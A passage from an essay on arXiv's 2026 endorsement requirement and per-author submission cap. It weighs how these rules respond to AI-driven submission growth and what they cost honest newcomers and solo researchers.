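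arXiv, the archive with the suspension rule, has to make such choices on a huge scale. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers there before peer review, and volunteer moderators check that each one is suitable. Newcomers have long needed some sign that they belong to the scientific community. Until January 2026, an email address at a university or research institute was usually enough. Now a first-time submitter generally needs an established arXiv author in the same field to endorse them.

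Standing can still replace an endorser, but less easily than before. Under the mathematics rules in *Math Endorsement*, newcomers may get automatic endorsement only if they both have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted.

An arXiv endorsement is little evidence that a paper is right. Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, but they don't have to read it in detail or verify it. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field. The endorsement rule therefore uses credentials only to decide who can submit, and arXiv's moderators then look at the content.

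For an able outsider, though, this may be the only decision that matters. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor for an endorsement, but someone working alone has to write to strangers, and arXiv discourages asking many endorsers at once. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for an accommodation because of a disability and being told "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account of a dispute, and it doesn't show how many good papers the rule keeps out. arXiv can't easily count them because it never receives them. The people it turns away can publish elsewhere, but fewer specialists will see their work.

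arXiv tightened the rule because AI had weakened other signs of quality. As Data & Society explains, readers used to take good prose and a full list of citations as hints that the work behind them was good, and an AI model can now supply both for a meaningless paper. The growth in submissions has come mainly from new submitters. When polish tells moderators less, they have more reason to fall back on who the author is, which is hard on honest newcomers who happened to arrive at the same time.

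### A limit for everyone

In October 2026 arXiv began limiting all submitters, whatever their field or standing, to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and those in September 2026 led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

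Before AI, hardly anyone could write papers fast enough to cause trouble, and moderators dealt individually with the few who did. That no longer works, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council (quoted in Gault, 2026). He says a fairly small share of authors submit so many poor papers that other people's good papers wait days or weeks for moderators to get to them.

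The two rules deal with different parts of the problem:

| | Endorsement | Two papers a month |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Who may submit | How much anyone may submit |
| What it looks at | Earlier papers, affiliation, contacts | Only the number of submissions |
| Who bears the cost | Able newcomers without contacts | Anyone with more than two good papers |
| How to get round it | Find an undemanding endorser | Have co-authors submit instead |

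A Fields medallist and a student who has just found an endorser can submit the same number of papers each month. Neither loses much under this limit, because few people write more than two good papers a month. Moderators also don't have to decide whether a prolific author is talented or spamming, a decision in which they would find it hard to ignore reputation.

In practice, the limit still doesn't affect everyone quite equally, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. telescoper (2026), a blogger on astrophysics, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit, which somebody who works alone can't do.

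Avasthi (2026) objects more fundamentally that researchers who use AI well may get from one result to the next in days, but the limit holds them to a pace that arXiv based on its volunteers' spare time rather than on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit of two a month, so a moderator who wrongly rejects a paper uses up half of its author's monthly allowance. These rules seem to harm a small number of people. But moderators' time was already scarce, and without a limit the fastest submitters were taking up time that could have gone to everyone else's papers.

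The early figures don't show a fall in submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. One month's figure isn't enough to tell how many there would have been without the cap. But a cap on each person does little to slow growth that comes from more people submitting, especially if most of the new submitters send only one or two papers. The cap also doesn't help whoever has to decide which of those papers to read closely.
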